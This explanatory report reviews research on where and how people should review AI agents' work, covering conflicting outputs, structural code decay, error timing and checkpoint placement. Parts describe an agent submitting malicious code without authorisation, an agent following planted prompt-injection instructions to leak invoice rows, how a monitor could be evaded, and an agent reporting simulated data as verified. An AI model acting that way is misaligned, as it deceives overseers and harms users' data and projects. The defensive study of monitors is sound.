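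Reviewers can also supply facts the agent lacks. A purchasing manager may know that the supplier agreed by phone to payment within 30 days, even though no email mentions it. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Any participant could have corrected this, but only two noticed the assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In the later study, people who saw the agent's assumptions in a separate list praised the list, and some used it to find errors.

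The user also decides how much an error matters. One participant, who noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes, thought this was "probably good enough". Another user might have needed all six, and no one could tell from the agent's work alone whether five was enough.

Human review has also stopped deliberate harm. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project without authorisation, and the project's maintainer refused it. However, AISI's *Incident Report* warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

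### Experts on their own projects

Experts reviewing changes to their own software may do better than the participants in these experiments, because they know the code and will have to deal with the consequences of errors they miss. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if it mattered. But the experiments also made reviewing easier in some ways. The programs were short, and half of the answers in the final aquarium-style study were wrong, so people had reason to be suspicious. A maintainer may have to review a change across dozens of files from an agent that is usually right.

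It is unclear how much expertise alone would help. Dissanayake and colleagues found that more skilled programmers caught more defects. Kaufman and Murali, with more than twice as many participants, found no evidence that experience, knowledge of Python or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. The tasks differed, so both results could be right.

The best evidence on experts comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents solve real problems from open-source projects and automated tests check their solutions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI contributions. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed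 the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so the share could be quite different for current agents in normal use.

These maintainers did not treat a passing test as sufficient, unlike many of the laboratory participants and some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed. But maintainers can refuse working code because it is hard to maintain or does not fit the project, so a high refusal rate does not show how many hidden defects they found, or how many remained in the code they would have accepted.

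Records of ordinary projects have the same limitation. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code, and 54.9% of the merged ones without further changes. Some of the revisions to the rest may have corrected errors, and others may have been routine polishing. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on 717 manually inspected pull requests, concludes that the outcome alone is not enough to judge an agent's work. Earlier research cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent, and that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no record of human review.

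*Who Finishes the Job?* looks for missed errors more directly. It compares how often merged code from agents and from humans later gets fixed. This can reveal defects that got past review, but only after someone has found them.

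## Can a checkpoint catch steps that are each acceptable but wrong together?

A checkpoint can catch such steps only if the reviewer or supporting software compares each proposal with earlier work. A reviewer who judges every proposal on its own can be right each time and still approve proposals that conflict with one another.

Suppose the purchasing manager approves a contract in March that makes one supplier the company's only source of cardboard boxes. In May, an agent drafts a contract for the same boxes with a second supplier. The price is good and every clause is sound, so a manager who reads only this contract should approve it, even though the company cannot honour both contracts.

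If every contract passes a test that looks at one contract at a time, then no contract has the fault the test looks for, but the contracts may still conflict with each other. Such a test can establish that every contract has a liability clause, but not that no two contracts promise exclusivity or that total spending stays within the budget, because those depend on the contracts taken together. Reading each contract more carefully does not help. A reviewer who catches every fault inside individual contracts can still miss every conflict between them.

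A joint inconsistency is a conflict between outputs that are each plausible on their own. A related problem, the cumulative violation, occurs when a proposed action is wrong only because of what the agent did earlier.

### How quickly conflicts accumulate

Suppose a reviewer accepts 50 outputs for one project, seeing them one at a time and never comparing them with each other. The outputs form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. If each pair has a 0.2% chance of conflicting, independently of the others, the expected number of conflicts is 1,225 × 0.002, or about 2.5. The chance of at least one conflict is 1 − 0.998^1,225, or about 91%.

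The 0.2% is an invented figure, but the growth in the number of pairs is not. Doubling the outputs roughly quadruples the pairs.

| Outputs | Pairs | Expected conflicts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 20 | 190 | 0.38 | 32% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 2.45 | 91% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 9.9 | over 99.9% |

Real conflicts are unlikely to be independent. An output that misstates the delivery terms may conflict with ten others. If conflicts cluster like this, the expected number stays the same, but more projects have none. Outputs can also agree because they share a mistake, which comparing them would not reveal.

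A reviewer who remembers the previous five outputs can compare each new one with them, but this covers only 235 of the 1,225 pairs, about a fifth. Some conflicts also involve more than two outputs. For example, any two of three purchases may fit the budget while all three exceed it.

### Code that works alone and fails together

Version control, the software programmers use to combine their changes, warns them when two changes edit the same lines. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) describes two patches (sets of code changes) that are each correct alone and merge without a warning, but together make a program return out-of-date prices. One patch makes the program store prices it has already looked up, so that it can answer later requests faster. The program can then return an old price whenever one part of it changes a price without clearing the stored copy. The two patches don't have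 to edit the same file for this to happen.

To detect such faults, the benchmark runs the same tests on each patch alone and then on both together, and counts the tests that pass with each patch alone but fail with the combination. It also runs a version in which the second agent can see the first agent's change before writing its own, to estimate how many failures better coordination could prevent. At a checkpoint, a reviewer deciding on the second patch needs test results for the combined program, because results for the patch alone cannot show this fault.

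Coordination can fail often when tasks conflict. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), agents that worked in parallel without knowing about each other succeeded on 51% to 54% of complementary tasks but only 10% to 16% of contradictory ones, depending on how their changes were combined. With open-weight models, adding a model to reconcile the two changes raised success on contradictory tasks from 9% to 19%. The best parallel arrangement with reconciliation reached 28% for these models, compared with 60% when one agent finished and handed its work to the next. Reconciling two finished but incompatible changes is therefore harder than preventing the conflict, which bears on when a review should take place.

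The incompatible assumptions can be small. *The Specification Gap* (2026) describes two agents that write parts of the same program. One stores students, courses and scores as lists, and the other uses dictionaries, which look up each value by a key. Either choice is reasonable, but code that appends a student to a list fails on a dictionary.

Other conflicts come from an instruction with several meanings. *Position* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a paper about shared records for software projects, describes a hypothetical team that asks its agents to make slow tools "asynchronous", so that other work can continue while a tool runs. One agent returns a job number that the caller can use to ask for the result later. Another changes the form of the call but still makes the caller wait. A third expects the tool to send a message when it finishes. Each patch passes its own tests, but the parts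 now use different definitions of a finished call. A reviewer could approve any one of these patches, but approving all three is an error, and a reviewer who sees only one has no reason to suspect that the others exist.

### Duplication and structural decay

A duplicated function is harmless when someone approves it. Suppose an agent writes a new function to total a member's charges because it didn't find the existing one. Both give the right answer. If a programmer later updates how one of them treats refunds, the other will be wrong, and the total a member sees will depend on which function the page uses.

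*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents add significantly more redundant code than human contributors do, but that reviewers expressed fewer negative emotions, such as anger or disgust, towards the agents' contributions. The paper interprets this as a blind spot, in which reviewers check whether the code works but not whether the project already contains it. This is plausible because the existing code lies outside the change under review. But the tone of comments is weak evidence that reviewers missed anything, since they may have noticed the duplication and thought it unimportant, or asked for its removal in a neutral tone.

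Structure can also decay through many small additions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on 36 programming problems split into 196 stages. At each stage, an agent had to extend its own earlier code to meet a new requirement. The requirements described only what the program should do, so the agent chose the internal design. For example, one problem began with a tool that searches Python files and later added other programming languages. An agent that had built Python into every part of the tool would have to rewrite much of it.

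Orlanski and colleagues measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that is in functions with more than 10 independent paths through them. They calculated each function's complexity by multiplying its number of paths by the square root of its length in lines. For example, a program might have two functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each, and one with 12 paths and 100 lines. Their complexities are 20, 20 and 120, so erosion is 120/160, or 75%.

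Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. The average number of highly complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7, and structural duplication rose by 96%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, handling seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches instead of one helper function. A reviewer who saw only the latest pair could reasonably accept it, but the repetition would be obvious to anyone who opened the whole function.

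In 473 human-written Python projects, erosion rose in 53% of cases, and by smaller amounts. The comparison is loose because a stage in the benchmark adds a whole feature, while a commit (a saved change) in a real project may alter a few lines. The agents also had no reviewer and were told only to solve the problem. Instructions about code quality made their initial code cleaner but did little to slow the decay. The strongest model passed every test at only 14.8% of stages. The models tested, such as GPT-5.5, are no longer the newest.

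Evidence from established projects is more reassuring. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, compared 74 Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar projects that had not. They followed each project from six months before adoption to six months after, and counted four kinds of structural fault that software can detect. One is a circular dependency, where two parts of a program need each other, so programmers cannot easily change either one alone.

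The number of faults hardly changed after adoption (+1.1%), while the amount of code grew by 12.8% relative to the comparison group. Faults per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7%. Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading this as an improvement, because the projects had about as many faults as before, spread over more code. The data are compatible with anything from an 8% fall to an 11% rise in the number of faults, so they do not rule out a moderate decline in quality.

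Both results can be true, because *SlopCodeBench* mainly measures code inside functions, whereas Larsen and Moghaddam looked at connections between larger parts. They cite an earlier study by He and colleagues in which code complexity rose by 41% in 806 projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. They suggest that AI tools may write more complicated code within modules while respecting the boundaries between them, but they have not tested this. Their projects also had an existing structure and human maintainers, while the benchmark's agents started from scratch. A program with no circular dependencies can still contain three incompatible definitions of a finished call, and neither study measured whether the software still followed its designers' intentions.

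### Conflicting assumptions in a long report

Reports have no equivalent of a combined test run. Suppose an agent drafts a ten-section report for the board, and a manager approves each section as it arrives. The second section assumes that the market will grow by 4% a year. The seventh recommends a new warehouse that pays for itself only if the company's sales grow by 9% a year. Either figure could be defensible, and the company might plan to gain market share. But if the report never connects the two figures, the board could approve the warehouse without realising that the recommendation depends on sales growing faster than the market.

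*ReportLogic* (2026) describes this pattern in long research reports written by AI, where numbers are often reasonable individually but are not reconciled across sections. The observation comes from an analysis of reports that frequently lost in comparisons with others, so it may exaggerate how common the problem is in better ones. The same analysis found paragraphs joined by words such as "however" even though the argument did not advance, which would wrongly reassure a reader who checks for smooth transitions.

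*Lost in Stories* (2026) tests consistency in fiction, using 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Its automated checker extracts possible errors, pairs the passages that contradict each other and assembles the evidence for each contradiction. A reviewer of a report can do something similar by listing its figures, dates and assumptions in one table and comparing entries about the same quantity. In the warehouse example, the 4% and the 9% would then appear side by side. Unlike a character's eye colour, though, a growth rate can legitimately vary within a report if the report explains why.

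### When permitted actions add up to a violation

Cumulative violations also involve an order of events. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who has an agent reconcile supplier invoices. The agent may send the outside auditor only the totals. While reading the files, it follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

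The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the filename looks normal. The request is wrong because of what the file contains and what the user said at the start, neither of which appears in the request. A local violation, such as sending the file to a stranger, would be visible in the request itself.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that follows where files come from. It records the calls that the agent actually makes and ignores the agent's own description of them. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor applies a lineage rule, under which the file inherits the ancestry of every input the monitor observed. If *z′* is the new file, *z₁* to *zₖ* are its inputs and *L* stands for a file's set of ancestors, the rule is:

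*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z₁*) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*zₖ*)

The rule is deliberately cautious, so the raw rows remain in the ancestry of report.csv even if the agent renames the file, copies it twice or uses only part of the data. But ancestry alone cannot show whether the agent broke the user's restriction, because a correct table of totals also descends from the raw rows. The monitor must also compare how the agent derived the file with what the restriction allows.

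The monitor labels each proposed action "unknown" if the record is too incomplete to judge, "violation" if the projected effect breaks the user's policy, and "allowed" otherwise. If the monitor treated missing evidence as permission, an agent could get past it by using a tool whose effects are not recorded.

### The consent ledger experiment

To find out what reviewers need to see, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. The simplest showed a short description of the pending action. The second added the exact details of the call, such as the file and recipient. The third also included the user's original restriction and a complete chronological log of events.

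The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the consequence of the pending action. It put the user's restriction at the top, highlighted the relevant earlier events and linked them to the action in a short statement. In the invoice example, the reviewer reads that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The statement doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction.

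Each participant made 12 decisions, six of them about unsafe requests, which gave 960 decisions in total.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the call | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
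| Consent ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the first interface and the last. Giving people more information accounted for 27 of the 37 fewer unsafe approvals. The ledger's own effect, measured against the full log, is uncertain, and it may have helped substantially or not at all. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. There is better evidence that it saved a few seconds per decision.

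The ledger's figures mean that reviewers caught 76% of unsafe requests and wrongly rejected 14% of safe ones. If reviewers kept these rates in a workplace where 5% of requests were unsafe, about 1.5% of the approved actions would be unsafe, compared with 3.1% for the short description. Only about one in five of the requests they stopped would be unsafe. The rates would probably change in practice, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe and people who rarely meet an unsafe request may look less closely.

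The ledger showed no benefit in the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger, though thirty decisions per interface are too few to rule out a modest benefit. For example, an agent might copy invoice rows into a spreadsheet, use the spreadsheet to make a chart with the data embedded in it, and put the chart into a presentation. A single sentence about the presentation's origin may leave out the link that matters. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing a small diagram of the chain or a step-by-step derivation instead.

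The experiment also assumed that the consequence statement was correct. A wrong statement could mislead reviewers more than a raw log does, because they may think the analysis has already been done. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each statement to the events behind it and call for a study that shows people false or incomplete summaries.

### What the monitor caught by itself

In a separate test without participants, the monitor checked 120 violating and 120 harmless requests. It flagged 107 of the violations (89%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Of the harmless requests, it wrongly flagged five and returned "unknown" for two. It detected 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones.

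Hossain and colleagues then removed parts of the monitor to see what each contributed. Without its memory of earlier events, the monitor caught only 16 of the 80 cumulative violations. With the memory but without the links between files, it caught 48. Software also does badly when it looks at one step at a time, so human inattention is not the only cause of the difficulty.

The monitor also performed worse when it no longer compared actions with the user's restriction. Detection of cumulative violations fell to 30 of 80, and false alarms tripled to 15 of 120. A general warning that a file contains financial data is a poor substitute for this user's specific restriction, which allowed only totals.

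When the monitor blocked both violations and unknowns, it reduced runs with unsafe effects from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. These results are strong, but the conditions were favourable. The agents used small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the attacks were variations on 24 templates, and the monitor received a complete record of events, which real tools may not provide. With parts of the record missing, it caught 51 of 80 cumulative violations, and blocking unknowns reduced completion of legitimate tasks to 77%. Hossain and colleagues propose sending unknown cases to a person, along with a statement of what evidence is missing.

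### What a person who knows the whole project can add

A reviewer who knows the whole project may notice a conflict that isn't visible in any of the requests. The purchasing manager who negotiated the exclusive contract in March is likely to recognise the problem in May, even if the agent never opened that contract. People also know things that nobody has written down, for example that the company is quietly leaving a supplier.

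Some of this knowledge is hard to give to an agent. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, point out that human newcomers learn a system's structure over weeks by reading code and talking to colleagues, while a coding agent starts each session without memory of the project. Developers try to make up for this with context files, which are written instructions that the agent loads every session. In one project, the file included an instruction not to use a certain software library in part of the code, although the existing code already used it in 107 places. They argue that a human newcomer would ask a colleague whether to follow the file or the code. An agent faced with the same conflict may act without asking.

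But a human reviewer's advantage depends on knowing the project's commitments and being able to find the earlier work that a proposal affects. A person who joined last week and reviews one change at a time compares as few pairs as a simple filter would. An agent may well have read more of the code than its reviewer has.

A small experiment by Wang, Hao and colleagues gives some idea of how much the second condition matters. Ten experienced researchers and developers each reviewed the same two cases in three text formats. Both cases needed intervention, and the research team had already selected the relevant source fragments. The participants made no unsafe approvals in 60 responses. Their scores were almost perfect even when the fragments were not organised further, so the experiment does not show which format is best. It suggests that experienced people judge such conflicts well once someone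 has selected the relevant fragments for them. Because neither case contained a sound proposal, it does not show whether they would also have approved sound work.

Four arrangements make it more likely that the pieces reach the reviewer.

A written specification records the project's commitments. In the example of the asynchronous tools, a one-sentence rule that a call returns a job number would have let a reviewer reject the other two patches. But the specification has to be accurate, or its exceptions have to be marked. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 written rules about which parts of a program may use which, and confirmed that existing code already broke 33 of them when they were written. Several described a goal, such as replacing an old library. They recommend marking such rules as goals and listing the current exceptions, so that readers can tell a planned change from a mistake.

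A view of dependencies shows the reviewer which earlier outputs a proposal could affect. If each of 50 outputs shares a price, a definition or a resource with four others on average, the reviewer has 100 connected pairs to examine instead of all 1,225. For contracts, a simple register of products, exclusivity clauses and delivery dates would be enough. The register won't include connections that nobody thought to record, so the other 1,125 pairs are less likely to conflict but still could.

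When one person reviews every output, they can compare each new one with those they remember. Suppose a company instead divides the 50 outputs equally among five reviewers to save time. Each reviewer sees ten outputs and can compare 45 pairs, for a total of 225. The remaining 1,000 pairs, or 82%, are split between reviewers, so no one sees both outputs and can notice a conflict between them. A single reviewer has access to all the pairs but has to do five times as much reading.

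When reviewers change, a record of past decisions can replace part of what the earlier reviewers remembered. Wang, Hao and colleagues imagine a company that has decided to stop giving its agents broad access rights. Several releases later, an agent working from an old version of the code reuses a convenient function that grants them. The tests pass because the test environment allows everything. A reviewer who took part in the decision might recognise the function, but a new reviewer would need a record of what the company decided, why, and which exceptions have expired. The experiment did not follow any project across several releases, so the case for such records still rests on argument.

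In a periodic review, someone checks the whole work for problems that develop too slowly to appear in any single change. In the benchmark run described earlier, a reviewer would have read the whole main function after a few stages instead of only the latest addition. For a report, one person would read all ten sections together before the board receives them. Larsen and Moghaddam advise teams to track the number of structural faults as well as faults per line, and to look again after a year or more, because the trend was still changing at six months. A periodic review can stop only what the project has not yet committed.

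### Automated checks for drift

Software can do some of this comparison continuously. In *The Spec Growth Engine*, Grabowski (2026) proposes a system in which every part of a program has a short specification that states what it offers and which other parts it uses. The system makes one map of the connections between parts from the specifications and another from the code, then compares them whenever someone proposes a change.

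Four kinds of mismatch block the change: code that belongs to no specification, a connection that no specification declares, use of another part's internal files, and a connection to a part that does not declare what it offers. Other mismatches only produce a warning. These include a declared connection that the code does not use, a public function missing from the specification, and promised behaviour that no test covers.

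Grabowski says this system makes silent disagreement between specification and code structurally impossible. That claim is too strong, because the blocking checks on his own list concern ownership and connections, and a program can pass them all while behaving wrongly. The stale prices would pass if the connections between the two patches were properly declared. A test could catch them, but a missing test triggers only a warning. Grabowski also gives no measurements of how many conflicts the system finds.

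Its check for duplicates has a similar limit. Each part declares what it can do under a fixed name, such as "pdf-to-text", and the system flags two parts that declare the same name. If one agent registers "pdf-to-text" and another registers "read-pdf", the duplicate goes through unless someone notices that the two names mean the same thing.

An automated check finds a conflict only if someone has specified that conflict or the kind of conflict it is. The detector in *The Specification Gap* did not need a rule about students, because it looked for any field to which two agents had given different data types. It found all three such conflicts in the example. But if both agents stored students in a list, it would not detect that one included former students and the other didn't.

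Many rules never become checks. Ghimire and Damian found 357 sentences in context files that restricted how parts of a program may depend on each other, but could turn only 176 of them into automated checks. Their checker also raised false alarms and missed violations. Of the 51 rules it reported as broken from the start, human review confirmed that 33 were. Of 40 sampled rules it reported as intact, five had violations.

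Ghimire and Damian confirmed new violations in only 14 of 7,480 later changes to code covered by a checkable rule. The rate was 0.29% for changes made with an agent's help and 0.16% for others, a difference that was not statistically significant with so few cases. These results are encouraging for explicit rules, but they provide little evidence about conflicts such as incompatible meanings of "asynchronous", for which these projects may have had no rule.

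Chen and Cheng (2026), in *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development*, accept this limit and build a procedure around it. Their project management software has about 1,300 generated tests and 28 automated gates that block faulty changes. One of the gates applies 188 rules. They treat a change that passes as free of the faults on their list, not as correct in general. When a fault gets through, people extend or correct the list, or rule explicitly on the case. People also judge whether the specification still suits the world, because a program that matches an outdated specification passes every gate.

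The same procedure would work for the box contracts. Once the manager has noticed the clash between the two suppliers, the company can have software compare every new contract with the exclusivity clauses already in force. The software will check all 1,225 pairs for this clash. It will not detect that two other contracts commit the same warehouse space on the same day unless someone has recorded which space each contract uses.

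## Where in an agent's run should the checkpoint stand?

Most long tasks probably need two checkpoints: an early one, once the agent has settled the facts that later work depends on, and another just before the first action the company cannot easily reverse. A reviewer who sees only the finished work can still reject it, but an error may have occurred many steps earlier and be hard to trace.

### Where errors enter a run

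In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents share a task. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure, when that fault became visible, and whether anything in the record contradicted it.

Errors usually entered early in a run. In the 88 runs from the larger of two public collections, the median error entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length.

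In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), an observation or message contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents did not use this evidence in 60 of those 68 runs (88%). Sometimes an agent mentioned the evidence and carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an agent stuck in a loop changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough to fix it in 35 runs. In 56 others, the error came from the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it even after being restored. A reviewer who sends work back therefore often has to correct the plan too.

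These results have several limits. An AI model, Claude, did the annotation, and the study reports no comparison with human annotators using the same protocol. A partial check found that, in 59% of the 88 runs, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the mistake that human labellers had called decisive. The systems are also older, from collections published in 2025. No people took part in the runs, and almost none of the runs touched an outside system. Successful runs may also contain evidence that seems to contradict them, so a reviewer who stopped every run with such evidence might raise many false alarms.

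### One run at three moments

These medians put the error near step 6 and the visible failure near step 28 in a run of 33 steps, the median length of the longer runs in the study. This is only an illustration, and the longer runs had a somewhat shorter median gap between the two, 18 steps.

Suppose the supplier contract takes the agent 33 steps. At step 4, the agent reads the supplier's email, which gives 30 days for payment. At step 6, it copies 90 days from last year's contract into its notes. It then uses the 90-day figure in the draft, a late-payment clause and a cash forecast, and presents the finished contract at step 28.

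At the plan stage, the manager sees "Draft a renewal from last year's contract at the new prices". The error does not exist yet, and the manager could prevent it by adding the new payment term, if they think of it. In the study, 37 of the 95 errors arose while a system was receiving its task or deciding what to do. Reviewing the first plan could have exposed at most those 37, and fewer if some occurred when the agents replanned.

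At step 10, the agent can show the manager a short list of the terms it intends to use, with the source of each. The manager can easily question "90 days, from last year's contract", and correcting it means redoing about four steps. The list is necessary because 71 of the 95 errors first affected an agent's plan, notes or beliefs, which a request to approve a single action would not normally show. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged recording the source of each stored fact to be the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more runs than any other control.

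At the end of the run, the manager sees a consistent contract. The late-payment clause and the forecast both fit the 90-day term, so the term looks deliberate. The email that contradicts it is one item in a long trace. A manager who remembers that the term should be 30 days can still catch the error, but then has to find everything that depends on it.

The check at step 10 can't replace a later one, because half of the errors in the study entered after the first 18% of the run. Even a well-timed check doesn't ensure that a person notices the error. According to the annotation, human review would have addressed only 31 of the 95 errors, while a written task contract would have addressed 64. Such a contract sets the goal, limits and acceptance criteria before work starts. Nobody has rerun these tasks with either control in place.

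### Why the finished work may not reveal the cause

Different internal faults can produce the same visible result. The agent may have put 90 days in the contract because it misread an email, used an old template or followed a mistaken instruction. If each cause would certainly produce the wrong term, seeing that term doesn't change how likely each cause is relative to the others, so the manager can correctly reject the contract and still not know what to fix.

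Wang and Wang (2026), in *The Observability Gap*, studied a coding agent that received human feedback only on its outputs. The agent wrote programs that generated a 3D scene with a house, two or three trees and one or two cars. An evaluator looked at the picture and checked whether every object was present, stood on the ground, had a plausible size and did not overlap another. Three groups of ten runs received increasingly detailed instructions, but no run met all four criteria.

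In the clearest example, the program treated the ground as an obstacle. Every tree and car touches the ground, so the program rejected every position until it ran out of time, and the trees and cars were missing from the picture. The evaluator correctly reported the missing objects but didn't identify the cause. The agent rewrote the placement code but left the house out of the collision check, and objects overlapped. The evaluator correctly reported the overlap, again without identifying the cause, and the agent put everything back into the check, including the ground, so the original failure returned.

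Wang and Wang then added one instruction about the code, to leave the ground out of the collision check. The agent succeeded within three rounds in all three new tests. The comparison is a little uneven because the other groups stopped after two rounds. The study also used only one task, one evaluator and one family of models. Since the instruction contained the diagnosis, the tests do not show that a reviewer who read the code would have made that diagnosis. Wang and Wang suggest showing reviewers something between the picture and the full code, such as a report of timeouts and repeated collisions.

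The evaluator could see that the scenes were wrong, so this problem matters less when the reviewer only has to accept or reject than when they have to tell the agent what to change or work out which other outputs share the fault.

A final reviewer may also lack the records needed to diagnose a problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Of these, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

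Even a full record can mislead reviewers. Wang, Wen and colleagues used one collection that included 58 longer runs. In 25 of these, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software, rather than any agent, printed the final answer. The human labellers attributed 21 of these 25 failures to a different agent.

### Four placements compared

| Checkpoint | What the reviewer can see | Main cost | What the reviewer can still prevent or undo |
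|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | The goal, method and limits, but no results | A decision with little information | Everything, since work has not begun |
| Approval per action | One action and its details | A pause for every action | That action, but not earlier effects |
| Milestone review | The facts, choices and partial results so far | Time to understand unfinished work | Uncommitted work, before more depends on it |
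| Final sign-off | The finished work and, if available, the trace | A long review, and perhaps redoing most of the run | Only the effects held back until then |

Plan approval works best when software can enforce the plan. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs laboratory experiments. A scientist approves the samples it may use, the objective, the number of injections into the instrument, and the method. The software then checks each submission against that approval instead of asking the scientist again. This can keep the agent within its budget, but it cannot ensure that the agent interprets the results correctly.

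Requiring approval for each action gives the most control over individual effects, but it can take more attention than the agent saves. One participant in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) said they would rather do the work themselves than check every step.

Milestone reviews avoid much of that burden. Zhou and colleagues observed eight people and found that they usually handled an error by checking the result, locating the mistake, correcting it and redoing the later steps. They used this pattern to calculate when an agent should ask for confirmation. In an experiment with 48 people, intermediate confirmation reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with confirmation only at the end, and 39 participants preferred it. These time and preference results don't establish that milestone reviews catch more silent defects.

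People who delegate long tasks also ask for such reviews. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 16 professionals write instructions for the same project twice, once for a colleague and once for an AI system. One told the AI to report daily on what it had learned, where it was stuck and whether its thinking had changed. Petridis and colleagues recommend early rough drafts, full test runs, and check-ins when the agent reaches a milestone or an ambiguity. The participants only wrote instructions, so the study did not test these ideas on running agents.

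A company can put checkpoints at more than one point in a run. Wang, Li and Tian note, for example, that the coding agent Devin has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the pull request. Final sign-off remains useful even after good milestone reviews, partly because the reviewer can't compare all the finished parts with each other until the end.

### How far apart should milestones be?

A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Let *t* be the time for one check, *s* the time to redo one step, *p* the chance of an error at each step and *k* the number of steps between checks. On average, an error occurs halfway between two checks, so the agent has to redo about *k*/2 steps. For a run of *n* steps, the expected time spent on checks and repairs is roughly:

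*nt*/*k* + *npsk*/2

This is lowest when *k* = √(2*t*/*ps*). If a check takes 30 seconds, redoing a step takes 20 seconds and 3% of steps introduce an error, the best interval is √(60/0.6), or 10 steps. In a run of 30 steps, checks and repairs then take about 3 minutes. Checking only at the end takes about 5 minutes, and checking every step takes about 15.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer finds every error at the next check. If the reviewer misses half of them, as people did in several experiments described earlier, some errors keep spreading and the agent has to redo more work.

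Wang, Wen and colleagues use a different model to show how much correction during a run can matter. In a run without errors, each step has a 3% chance of introducing one. While an error remains, each further step has a 5% chance of turning it into an irreversible failure. Without correction, only about 10% of runs avoid such a failure over 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of removing an existing error, about 60% avoid it. The rates are invented, and a person who checks every tenth step would not correct errors at that pace.

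Neither calculation says where to put a checkpoint when a single step, such as a payment, is much harder to reverse than the others.

### A placement rule

Reversibility and stakes determine the latest moment for a check. With *b* as the base rate and *c* as the catch rate, as before, let *D* be the cost of an error found after the action, *d* its cost if found before, and *r* the cost of a review, including time lost when the reviewer stops sound work. A check just before the action is worthwhile if:

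*b* × *c* × (*D* − *d*) > *r*

Suppose 5% of contracts are faulty and the manager catches half of those. A faulty contract costs $4,000 after it has gone out and $20 before. The expected benefit of a check is 0.05 × 0.5 × $3,980, or about $100, which justifies a $10 review. For an edit to a private draft, where a late correction costs only $5 more than an early one, the benefit at the same rates is about 13 cents.

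*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) similarly recommends sorting actions by reversibility and impact. Software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. Coarse categories stop too many safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

Some actions look easy to reverse but have high stakes because they can weaken later checks. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, agents may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They need approval by default to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, because a change there could alter their own permissions. They also need approval to submit a workflow, even when the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

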